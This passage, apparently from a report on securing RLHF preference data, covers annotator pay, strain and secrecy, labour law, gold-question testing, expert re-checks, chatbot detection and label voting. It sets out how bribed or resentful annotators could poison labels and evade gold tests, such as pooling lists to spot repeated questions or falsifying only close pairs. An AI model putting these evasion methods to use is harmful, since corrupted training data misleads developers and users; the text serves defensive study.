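In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk different amounts to put traffic camera images in chronological order. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, the method of payment mattered more than the amount. Paying by quota produced better work for less money than paying a piece rate.

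Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses for good work on the same platform. Bonuses improved the work only when they were large enough for workers to notice and extra effort could produce a better result. Extra effort probably helps a worker check whether a legal citation exists, but it may not help them choose the more touching of two poems.

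These experiments used short tasks and workers who had no reason to corrupt the results. They cannot show what happens when pay is so low that skilled annotators leave or give their work to a chatbot. "Alice", the annotator who told New Scientist that she used chatbots against the rules, partly blamed low pay. But the experiments count against the claim that paying more for the same task produces more accurate labels.

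### Time limits and unpaid hours

The American survey comes closest to linking conditions with accuracy. The Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. More than half of those who received an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, the respondents may not be typical, and nobody checked their labels. The figures are good evidence of what these workers experienced, but weaker evidence of how many errors they made.

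AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors to describe Outlier's time limits. An annotator who exceeds the allotted time can give up the task or continue at a lower pay rate. On some projects, anyone who also runs out of overtime gets nothing. An American teacher with a PhD corrected one of two problems that the system had flagged in a document, but could not find the other and ran out of time after two hours of work. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

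A limit like this can reward guessing. At $20 an hour and five minutes a pair, each pair in the example project pays $1.67. If a hard pair takes eight minutes to judge properly and annotators aren't paid for pairs that take more than five, a careful annotator earns nothing for it, while one who guesses in a minute earns $1.67. Even without a cut-off, at a piece rate the careful annotator would earn $12.50 an hour and the guesser $100.

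Annotators who face the same timer may all guess the same way, for example by choosing the longer answer. This would skew the labels much more than random clicks.

Unpaid hours also lower the effective hourly wage. John, a British annotator at Outlier, did 36 hours of paid work and 12 of unpaid training, which cut his pay from $15 an hour to $11.25. In the American survey, 66% of workers waited at their computers for at least three hours a week, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time without tasks. Someone who works the median paid week and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $11.76 an hour. Annotators who aren't paid to read instructions may skim them. An annotator in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that some colleagues stayed up all night to claim tasks as they appeared, though nobody has measured how accurate their overnight labels were.

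### How strain could shift preferences

Annotators under strain might judge differently even when they have enough time. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia, secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said he annotated pornography for eight hours a day, then worked a second job chatting with people as the human behind an AI sex bot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. The association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told AFP that labellers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them, without mental health support. The association, which has about 800 members, campaigns for better pay, mental health care and less restrictive non-disclosure agreements.

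Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain like this could push preference labels in a consistent direction. Distressed annotators, they propose, may favour answers that comfort a user immediately and unconditionally over answers that move on to practical help. They write the resulting preference as

p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability that an unstrained annotator prefers the comforting answer, f is the share of labels given under strain, and δ is how much strain raises that probability. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability by 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, and the comforting answer gets a reward lead of 0.12.

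RLHF can then amplify the effect. In the idealised version that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, a reward lead of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, a reward lead of 0.12 more than triples the odds.

Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because the shift affects the average of their labels. It would not make the estimate much more precise either. When n people share conditions and their judgements have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 200 people with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 200 labels, one from each person, carry about as much information as ten independent ones. A developer could also miss the problem when testing its reward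 model, because test labels from the same workforce would contain the same shift.

The parameter values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from annotators. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, not from people who rank answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study to check whether a set of measures can detect a comforting style in public models, but it could not show that annotators' strain caused that style.

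A buyer with good provenance records could test the hypothesis more directly by comparing each annotator's early and late choices on similar prompts and checking whether they change after a run of distressing items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their case would be weaker if preferences stayed stable after allowing for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions. A change in preferences would support their case but not prove it, since tasks may also change during a shift.

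### Secrecy about the client and the purpose

Annotators who don't know what a task is for arguably have less reason to care about it. Somali speakers in Kenya, for example, transcribed audio for Appen without knowing who wanted it, according to *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. They did this work during part of the period from 2005 to 2020, when US military agencies awarded Appen $17 million in contracts, including one worth $145,000 concerning the Rivet Joint spy plane.

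The headline goes further than what the reporters could establish. They could not tell whether their interviewees' projects were connected to the defence contracts, and they wrote that workers "may have" served the military. Appen did not respond. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* recounts the Bureau's earlier, firmer finding that workers in East Africa and South Asia unknowingly labelled images for facial recognition systems that Russia used to suppress dissent.

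These workers seem to have been careful. Ismail, who transcribed Somali recordings in a Kenyan refugee camp, often wondered what the recordings were for, but he still played muffled sentences three or four times because inaccurate work was sent back to him.

Chandler and Kapelner's *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013) tested whether workers label differently depending on what they are told about the purpose of a task. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers labelled the same medical images. Some were told they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, some were told nothing about the purpose, and others were told their labels would be thrown away. Workers who thought they were helping researchers labelled more images than those told nothing, but the quality of their labels was not significantly better. Quality fell only among workers who believed their labels would be discarded.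 Withholding the purpose did not by itself make labels worse, at least in this short and harmless task.

Disclosing a project's purpose may also lead some annotators to sabotage it. The contractor who told 404 Media about choosing the worst answers on purpose objected to the work itself, and a person who discovers halfway through a project that it serves an army may react the same way. It is safer to describe the purpose before people accept the task and let them decline without penalty. The description can leave out the client's name to keep it hidden from anyone hoping to bribe its annotators.

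Some projects fall well short of this. Dias's *Data Work Is Too Secretive* mentions "Spoofy Doo", a project on the Telus platform that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security camera footage. Dias could not identify the client.

### Fear of reporting a fault

In February 2026, Swedish newspapers reported that Sama's annotators in Nairobi were reviewing intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Grace told Arends that their work queues were empty by around midnight that day. She said a search for the leakers followed, with the warning "if we find you, we are going to deal with you", but it is unclear from her account who gave it. Another worker told PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* that some staff blamed the people who had talked to reporters for the loss of more than 1,000 jobs, and that anyone at Sama who reported a problem could quickly become a target.

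On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, most of whom worked on the Meta contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). The campaign group Oversight Lab said the workers had only six days' warning, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, which cites the Guardian.

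Meta's stated reason was that Sama did not meet its standards, but it did not specify which ones, according to Africanews' *Meta rompt avec son sous-traitant Sama, plus de 1 000 Kényans licenciés* (2026). LatestLY's *Meta AI Controversy* quotes Sama's reply that it had consistently met the required standards and that nobody had told it otherwise. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement told the BBC he suspected Meta meant "standards of secrecy". Neither company answered Arends. Sama has also defended its treatment of staff, pointing to its pay, benefits and on-site counselling. Grace said the counsellors spent their lunch breaks with top management.

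The reports of threats rest on workers' accounts, and the leak concerned users' privacy, not false labels. Threats matter for labels because frightened people are less likely to report a fault of any kind. The estimate that a secret scheme among ninety annotators would almost certainly be exposed assumed that each had a 5% chance of reporting it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, the probability that nobody reports the scheme rises from about 1% to 40%. For a scheme among five reviewers, it rises from 77% to 95%.

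Buyers have good reason to demand confidentiality, since annotators may see details of customers' private lives. Buyers can forbid annotators to publish what they see and still protect anyone who reports a problem to the buyer.

### Sudden loss of work

Kamau told Diario de León that contract non-renewals from January onwards had frustrated employees, and that "one or more" former workers had then given confidential information to journalists and others. He thought the reports about the footage were exaggerated, and he did not mention any false labels.

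People who lose their accounts usually lose the means to corrupt labels too. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended him over a policy breach while it owed him $20 to $30, which it never paid. That could have made him angry, but he could no longer label anything. An annotator who knows the job is ending but can still label is a greater risk. At five minutes a pair, 200 annotators working eight-hour days would produce 19,200 labels in one day of notice, nearly a fifth of the example project.

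Grace says the queues at Sama were empty weeks before the redundancy notices, which would have removed this opportunity. A buyer can remove it with less harm to the workers by paying them through the notice period without assigning tasks. At the example project's rates, one day of this would cost $32,000 in pay. Marking all labels made after the notice and checking more of them is cheaper.

The evidence that resentment leads to sabotage is weak. The one contractor who confessed to sabotage was not protesting against being dismissed, and workers dismissed at Sama reportedly turned to journalists, lawyers and a union.

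### Compelled labelling

People who cannot refuse a task might resist by doing it badly. In 2023 Rest of World reported that vocational schools in China were sending students to annotation companies for internships they needed to graduate. WIRED reported the same year that prisoners in Finland were labelling data for a start-up at €1.54 an hour, as one of the jobs available in prison. Low pay in custody raises questions about consent, but it isn't the same as forced labelling.

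Allegations against suppliers in Kenya are more serious, but they remain allegations. Kenyan labellers have accused Appen of modern slavery, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen*. Africanews reports that former Sama moderators described conditions similar to forced labour, and that nearly 200 of them went to court in 2023. These accounts contain no evidence that compulsion made anyone's labels worse, but a buyer doesn't need such evidence to refuse forced labour.

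### Terms a buyer can require

A pay floor should cover every hour an annotator has to spend on the project, including training and waiting. The main argument for it is fairness, since the experiments give little reason to expect higher pay alone to make labels more accurate. Hourly pay removes the reward for guessing quickly, but it can reward working slowly. A bonus for verified accuracy could help on tasks where more effort improves the labels.

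Paid training is cheap by comparison. Two hours for each of the 200 annotators would cost $8,000 at $20 an hour, about 5% of the project's pay. No experiment cited here shows how much training would improve the labels, but the survey's 87% figure suggests that many workers start tasks unprepared.

Realistic time limits cost more. If an average pair took seven minutes instead of five, total pay would rise by 40%, or about $67,000. The buyer can measure how long a pair takes by having a few dozen annotators work without a timer before it sets the budget. Annotators should also be paid for time spent on pairs they flag as impossible to judge, since otherwise guessing earns more than flagging.

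Suppliers sometimes change their practices when outsiders examine them. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, reports that after an assessment Appen improved its appeals process, stopped using screen-monitoring software and set up a forum where workers can discuss company policies. Fairwork does not report whether these changes affected the labels. Appeals may improve labels indirectly by correcting mistaken bans. Supplier records at Scale AI marked some contractors as mistakenly banned, and a buyer who discards such contractors' labels would lose honest judgements. Somebody other than the person or system that made the decision should hear the appeal.

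A reporting channel has to bypass the supplier's managers, who may be responsible for the fault. Annotators often don't know which developer they work for, so the contract can name an independent body that passes on reports without revealing the client. The contract should also forbid the supplier from trying to identify whoever made a report. This clause is supported by workers' accounts from Sama and by the reasoning that people who fear retaliation are less likely to report problems. Nobody has tested whether such a channel catches corrupted labels.

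A supplier's reputation does not replace these terms. Sama marketed itself as an ethical employer that paid living wages, yet Fairwork gave it 3 points out of 10, according to PressAfrik. In November 2026, Sama told creditors that it was winding down and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). If a supplier closes, its appeals process and the list matching code numbers to names can disappear with it. A buyer can ask for an independent third party to hold a copy of the list from the start.

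### Where the law stands

The EU's Platform Work Directive turns some of these terms into legal duties. The law presumes that a platform employs people whose work it directs and controls, unless the platform proves otherwise (Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Workers can also contest significant automated decisions and have a human review them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

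Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays EUobserver's reporting. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that treat platform workers as employees.

The directive covers online work only if it is done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based, as Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains. It therefore covers annotators in Lisbon but not in Nairobi. It probably wouldn't cover someone in Kenya working through a rented Italian account either, even though the supplier's records place that person in Italy.

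The directive bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, according to Europinione. A supplier that wanted to test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis in the EU would therefore need legal advice before measuring its annotators' distress, and perhaps before inferring it from their labels.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted a wider treaty, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, and says that the treaty covers data labelling. The treaty requires timely payment and clear information about pay. Workers can request a written explanation of automated decisions, such as suspension or non-payment, and a review that involves a human. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, but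 governments only have to consider extending this to people they do not classify as employees.

The treaty has no effect in a country until its government ratifies and implements it (Garcia, 2026, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*). The United States, where many of the largest buyers of labels are based, voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained. Negotiators also ran out of time to finish a recommendation with detailed guidance. The text does not settle the disputes over pay and employment status, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection*.

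Kenya has no law specific to annotation work, according to AFP, although its general Employment Act governed the redundancies at Sama. Annotators who work as independent contractors cannot rely on that Act's protection for employees. Unless Kenya ratifies the treaty, the pay floor and the right of appeal depend largely on what the buyer puts in the contract.

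## Testing annotators with questions whose answers are known

Fair pay and a safe way to report faults give annotators fewer reasons to submit bad labels, but they don't show a buyer which labels are bad. Buyers often check by mixing gold questions, which have known correct answers, into an annotator's ordinary work without announcing them. They then use the annotator's score on these questions to estimate the accuracy of their other labels.

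*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes comparing annotators' answers with known correct answers as one way to measure accuracy. The resulting score is meaningful only if annotators take as much care over the other items and can't tell which questions are tests. The paper also cites many studies in which crowdsourcing platforms could not reliably control quality or defend against cheating, so a buyer should not assume that a platform's built-in checks are enough.

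### Writing the questions

For a clear-cut task, such as marking photographs that contain a pedestrian, the buyer can have two experts label a set of photographs independently and keep the ones they agree on. The set needs a balance of "yes" and "no" answers. If 95% of the photographs contain no pedestrian, an annotator who always answers "no" scores 95% on gold questions drawn at random. The set also needs some harder cases, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, because someone who barely looks will get the easy ones right.

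Preferences are harder to turn into gold questions because two careful people can disagree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two chatbot answers about the history of the bed, from NVIDIA's first *HelpSteer* dataset. Both cover much the same history, and neither is clearly better.

A preference pair works as a gold question if one answer has a fault that anyone following the instructions must penalise, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The shorter answer should be correct in about half of the gold pairs. If the longer answer were always correct, an annotator could get a perfect score by always choosing it.

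The developer should write the answer key and keep it away from the supplier. A supplier that wants to look good has a reason to coach its annotators, and a bribed manager could pass the key on.

### What a wrong answer proves

Suppose an annotator deliberately corrupts a share q of their items, chosen at random, and never makes an honest mistake. Each gold question has a probability of 1 − q of escaping corruption. The probability that all n gold questions escape is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that the annotator gets at least one wrong is

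1 − (1 − q)^n

If 25 of the 500 items in each annotator's quota in the example project are gold questions, an annotator who corrupts 10% of their items has about a 93% chance of getting at least one gold question wrong. An annotator who corrupts 1% has only about a 22% chance. Raising the chance to 95% takes 29 gold questions at 10% corruption and 299, more than half the quota, at 1%. The 25 gold questions take up 5% of the labelling time, or about $8,300 of pay across the project.

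Honest annotators also make mistakes. Someone who is wrong 10% of the time misses 2.5 of 25 gold questions on average and has the same 93% chance of missing at least one. If the buyer dismissed everyone who missed a question, it would dismiss about 186 of 200 such annotators. One miss therefore doesn't show that an annotator is corrupting labels, and the buyer has to choose how many misses should trigger a closer look.

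The table assumes that honest annotators are wrong 10% of the time. The saboteurs in the last two columns deliberately mislabel a fifth or a tenth of their items and are wrong 10% of the time on the rest.

| Misses out of 25 that trigger a review | Honest annotators flagged, out of 200 | Chance of flagging someone who clicks at random | Chance of flagging someone who corrupts 20% | Chance of flagging someone who corrupts 10% |
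|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 20 | Over 99% | 87% | 53% |
| 6 or more | 7 | Over 99% | 74% | 33% |
| 7 or more | 2 | 99% | 58% | 18% |
| 8 or more | Fewer than 1 | 98% | 40% | 9% |

All of these thresholds catch random clicking, but none reliably catches an annotator who corrupts a tenth of their work. Even a sensible threshold can flag mostly honest people. If five of the 200 annotators corrupt 20% of their items and the threshold is six misses, the buyer would expect to flag about four of the five, along with six or seven honest annotators.

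Giving the ten or so flagged people a second set of 25 questions would cost about $420 in pay. On the same assumptions, about three of the five saboteurs would fail both tests, and the chance that any honest annotator would fail both is about one in five. Giving everyone 100 gold questions from the start would cost about $33,000. A threshold of 17 misses would then catch about 73% of those who corrupt a tenth of their work and flag about four honest people.

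The second test assumes that an honest person's mistakes are independent. But an annotator who has misunderstood an instruction will fail again for the same reason, so someone should read the wrong answers before anyone loses their job. If many annotators miss the same question, the answer key is probably wrong or the instructions are unclear, and the buyer should drop that question from everyone's score.

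### The square-root rule

A common rule of thumb is to give each annotator as many gold questions as the square root of the number of labels they provide. For 500 labels this is about 22, close to the 25 in the example. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, trace the rule to research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. It applies when the buyer works in two stages, first judging each annotator's quality from the gold questions alone, then using that judgement to interpret their other answers.

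The rule was not designed to catch saboteurs. The chance of catching one depends on the number of gold questions and the share of corrupted items, not on the size of the quota. An annotator with 100 items would get ten gold questions under the rule, and one who corrupted 10% of the items at random would have just a 65% chance of getting at least one gold question wrong. Annotators with small quotas therefore need more gold questions than the rule gives them.

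### Gold questions for preference data

Liu and colleagues argue that a good gold question looks like the ordinary items and has an answer that is certain. To find such questions cheaply, they use a reward model trained on other preference data to predict, for each new pair of answers, the probability that one is preferred. They keep the pairs whose probabilities are furthest from 50% and suggest that human experts then filter them.

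On most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the 10% it was most certain about. GPT-4, not people, supplied the preferences in one of the six. Agreement just above 90% could still leave many wrong answer keys, so the human filter is important. If one in ten keys were wrong, an annotator with a 10% error rate would appear to miss about 4.5 of 25 questions instead of 2.5.

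The reward model could also have learned from poisoned labels. It might then be very certain of a false answer, and a gold test that used that answer would penalise honest annotators. Experts should check the candidate questions without seeing the model's choice.

Liu and colleagues combine gold questions with a payment scheme that pays everyone a base amount and adds a bonus for those who pass the test. Their mathematical model assumes that annotators adjust their effort to the test. Someone who is almost certain to pass can work a little less carefully, so annotators tend to drift towards the pass mark. This makes extra gold questions less useful than ordinary statistics would suggest. If effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the number of questions n grew, but with strategic annotators it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n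 log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 would then cut it by a factor of only about 2.4. They recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred.

In a test of the questions, 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, each chose the safer of two answers in nine pairs, two of which were gold. Half the annotators received gold pairs picked by the reward model. The other half received the same pairs with a sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Annotators who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

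Annotators who passed the model's gold pairs were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and those who failed at least one were right on 81.1%. For the attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The realistic gold pairs therefore separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better. But the evidence is weak, because the two gaps differ by only about four percentage points, and one answer changes a person's score on seven pairs by 14.

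The attention checks could also penalise careful annotators. In one, the prompt asked how to use social media to hurt a former partner, and the added sentence told annotators to select the harmful answer. An annotator who judged the answers carefully but overlooked that sentence would fail.

### Showing annotators their mistakes

Gold questions measure accuracy whether they are hidden or visible, but visible ones can also improve it, because annotators see straight away whether they answered correctly. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around every face in a photograph, and found that accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. Of the five remedies they tried, only visible gold improved the results. The other four were paying per face, paying a bonus after the task, splitting the task up, and having workers improve each other's boxes.

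Testing workers both before the task and at intervals during it maintained quality better than either alone, and warnings and bonuses tied to the results helped further. The best version adjusted the testing to each worker and was 7.5% more accurate than using no visible gold. The bonus alone had not worked, so a buyer who copies Liu and colleagues' payment scheme might get better results by also telling annotators where they went wrong.

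The result comes from a task with right answers. In preference work, annotators also learn from feedback the taste of whoever wrote the answer key, and Hettiachchi and colleagues note that training examples can introduce bias. If the longer answer usually won in the visible questions, annotators would learn to prefer length. Visible questions also stop being a useful test once people have seen the answers, so it is safer to use them for training and measure accuracy with a separate hidden set.

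Writing enough gold questions is expensive. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe earlier work in which a program generated them, raising the proportion of gold questions without raising costs. For preference data, a program could take an answer that experts had approved and insert a known fault, for example by doubling a dose or replacing a real court case with an invented one. An expert should check a sample of the edited answers, because an automatic edit may leave an answer correct or damage it so badly that annotators recognise the test.

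### How annotators get past the test

Annotators can learn to recognise gold questions if the buyer reuses a small pool. They already trade advice in private groups, and a few of them comparing notes can find the items that repeat. This is especially easy in the example project because every ordinary pair goes to one person, so any pair that two annotators have both seen must be gold.

Suppose ten annotators share lists of everything they label, and each receives 25 gold questions at random from a pool. With a pool of 50, nearly all of one annotator's gold questions would also appear on a colleague's list, compared with about 37% with a pool of 500. An annotator could use a match only if a colleague had already seen the question. Someone who runs 40 accounts, as the account trader Mugo claimed to, can compare lists without any colleagues. Even with a pool of 500, about 86% of the gold questions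 on one account would also appear on at least one of the others.

The buyer can use each gold question once, which takes 5,000 questions for the example project. If two experts each spend five minutes checking a question and earn $50 an hour, this costs about $42,000, compared with about $4,200 for a pool of 500. A cheaper compromise is to retire questions after a few uses and to send some ordinary pairs to several annotators, so that a repeated pair is not always a gold question.

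An annotator who is accurate on every subject but one can pass without recognising any gold questions. In the example project, a bribed annotator falsifies the pairs about the product, about five out of 500. If the buyer draws the 25 gold questions at random from the whole project, there is only about a 22% chance that any of them concerns the product, and one wrong answer looks like an honest error.

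Gold questions on the sensitive subject can expose targeted falsification. If five of the 25 concern the product, an annotator who always falsifies such pairs misses all five. An honest annotator with a 10% error rate misses three or more less than 1% of the time, so flagging everyone who misses at least three would flag about two of 200 honest annotators. Someone who falsifies only half of the product pairs has a 59% chance of being flagged. But the buyer has to guess the subject in advance, and covering ten subjects with five questions each would take 50 questions per annotator.

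The biggest gap in this test is contested judgements. A saboteur who knows how the test works can label every clear-cut product pair honestly and falsify only the close ones. Gold questions can't cover close pairs, because these have no correct answer to put in the key. A few false labels can also change the winning answer most easily when the pair is close.

### Expert checks of ordinary work

Random expert re-checks fill part of this gap. After the annotators have finished, the developer picks ordinary pairs at random, and an expert labels them again without seeing the original labels. Annotators cannot know in advance which pairs will be checked. The expert should work for the developer, since the supplier's own reviewers may have changed the labels.

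An expert would need about 167 hours to re-check ten pairs from each annotator in the example project. This would give the overall rate of disagreement to within about two percentage points, but reveal little about any one annotator. Some of the disagreement will be a matter of taste, so a second expert should label part of the sample to show how often two experts disagree.

On a sensitive subject, a much smaller sample can reveal a targeted attack because the disagreements mostly go in one direction. Suppose annotators and experts each prefer the critical answer in 90% of pairs about a product, and their exceptions are unrelated. In 100 honestly labelled pairs, there would be about nine disagreements in each direction. If someone had switched 40 of those labels to favour the product, the expert would prefer the critical answer and the label the favourable one in about 45 pairs, with the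 opposite disagreement in only about five. This check takes a little over eight hours.

The same comparison works for contested subjects if the developer asks several experts and compares overall shares instead of individual labels. If experts prefer an answer 60% of the time and annotators prefer it 40% of the time, either someone has interfered or the two groups have different tastes. The developer needs to find out which is true before correcting anything.

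Statistical models can make re-checks more efficient. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite one that picks the answer that would most help correct the results and expose faulty workers if checked. A saboteur who can predict which items will be re-checked could avoid corrupting them, so part of the sample should remain random. Pairs on which two experts agree can then serve as new gold questions for annotators who have not seen them.

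### When the annotator may be a chatbot

Gold questions with clear answers do little to catch people who use chatbots, because chatbots usually get such questions right. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) review earlier research and conclude that language models pass ordinary attention checks, arguably better than people do. A developer could test several current chatbots on candidate questions and keep some that experts answer correctly and chatbots don't, but would have to replace these as the models improved.

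Xu and Malkin also ran surveys with 250 paid participants in the United States in mid-2025. They suspected chatbot use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, although they admitted only people with approval rates above 98%. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that someone works unaided. Copy-and-paste records were a relatively reliable sign of chatbot use, but the researchers could not confirm who had used one. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

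Suppliers also rely on human reviewers. Cox obtained instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects. These prohibited detection tools such as GPTZero because they "are not reliable", and barred reviewers from using AI, including Grammarly and machine translation. Reviewers learned to look for repeated words, very fast work and punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many em dashes. They were also told, "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue."

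The advice about patterns is sound, but the evidence on detectors is more favourable than the document suggests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching chatbot versions. On medium and long passages, GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 1% of the human texts and missed at most 5% of the chatbot ones. When a tool designed to disguise chatbot writing had rewritten the chatbot passages, GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories, while Pangram, a rival detector, still caught nearly all the longer ones. It was therefore reasonable to distrust GPTZero, but not to rule out every detector.

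Newer results are stronger. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave documents to general-purpose models with a simple prompt and no special training. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. For news articles published after the models' release, the team had no independent record of authorship and compared the models' answers with Pangram's, so those results measure agreement with Pangram, not accuracy.

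These texts averaged 751 words, and annotators seldom write that much. Someone who only ranks answers may leave no text at all, and the justifications in NVIDIA's later project were 10 to 50 words long. Jabarian and Imas found that detectors did worse on passages under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged about 1.9% of short product reviews written by people, and GPTZero about 3%.

At a false-flag rate of 1.9%, an honest annotator who wrote 500 short justifications would have nine or ten flagged. One who pasted in chatbot text for a tenth of them would have nearly sixty flagged, and one who did so every time would have nearly all flagged. The total is far better evidence than any single flag, which supports the instruction to judge the overall pattern. But false flags may be more common for certain writing styles, so the developer should compare annotators with colleagues who write similar English.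 Desai and colleagues measured false accusations only on English texts, so the risk for annotators working in other languages is unknown.

Detectors have more trouble when a person and a chatbot share the work. When people supplied the ideas and a chatbot wrote or polished the prose, the leading commercial models recognised the prose as AI-written only about 77% to 81% of the time. The opposite case matters more for preference labels, because an annotator can ask a chatbot which answer is better and then explain the choice in their own words. The closest test by Desai and colleagues used stories that people wrote from a model's ideas. Detection of the borrowed ideas ranged from 30% for one leading model to 98% for another, and nobody has shown that the 98% rate holds for a two-sentence justification.

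Human reviewers vary just as much in how well they spot chatbot text. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people did only slightly better than chance. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), a majority vote of five people who often used such tools for writing beat every automatic detector tested, even on disguised articles. A supplier should choose reviewers who know chatbot writing well and test them with texts of known origin, just as it tests annotators.

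The instructions Cox obtained also forbade reviewers to tell people why they were suspected, since knowing would help them hide. The rule protects the detection method, but an honest annotator can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. The supplier can show the evidence to whoever hears the appeal, and the annotator can defend the work by explaining, in a live call, how they judged a few recent pairs.

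## Collecting several labels per item and combining them

Having several annotators label the same item independently (redundancy) lets the buyer check the close pairs that gold questions can't cover. The buyer then needs a rule for combining the labels. Some rules that filter out careless annotators also give extra influence to a saboteur who behaves well most of the time.

### Majority voting

Majority voting is the simplest rule for combining labels. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) calls it naive but widely used. Suppose 4% of the annotators in the example project, eight of the 200, always answer wrongly, and each pair goes to three annotators drawn at random. Two or more of the eight would be assigned to the same pair only about 0.41% of the time. If honest annotators never made mistakes, voting would therefore cut the share of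 wrong answers from 4% to about 0.41%.

Honest annotators' mistakes weaken this protection a lot. If they are wrong 10% of the time, the corrupt group raises the error rate of single labels by 3.6 percentage points, from 10% to 13.6%. With three labels per pair, the group still raises the majority's error rate by 2.2 points, from 2.8% to 5.0%. About 11% of pairs receive exactly one corrupt vote, which wins if either honest annotator makes a mistake, so the majority is wrong on 19% of those pairs. Five labels per pair would reduce the increase to 1.1 points.

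These figures assume that every pair has a right answer. On contested pairs, voting can increase a small corrupt group's effect. Suppose 60% of honest annotators prefer answer A, and the eight corrupt annotators always choose B. With single labels, A's share falls from 60% to 57.6%, a drop of 2.4 points. With a majority of three, A wins 64.8% of pairs if everyone is honest and 61.3% if the eight take part, a drop of 3.5 points. Voting reduces a small group's effect only where more than about 80% of honest annotators agree.

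Voting also exaggerates preferences. If people prefer A by 60 to 40, a reward model trained on single labels would learn a reward lead of 0.41 for A, but one trained on the majority of three labels would learn a lead of 0.61. A developer can avoid this by training on all three labels as separate comparisons and using the vote only to find pairs that need another look.

### Paying for extra labels

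Three labels per pair would raise the example project's pay from about $167,000 to $500,000, and a supplier with Mercor's ratio would charge about $750,000. The buyer can get the same majority answers for less by collecting two labels and ordering a third only when they differ. With the error rates above, two labels differ on 23.5% of pairs, so the average pair needs 2.2 labels and the pay comes to about $373,000. Annotators should not be able to tell when they are giving the third label, because that label alone decides the pair, and a saboteur who knew this could give false labels only on those pairs.

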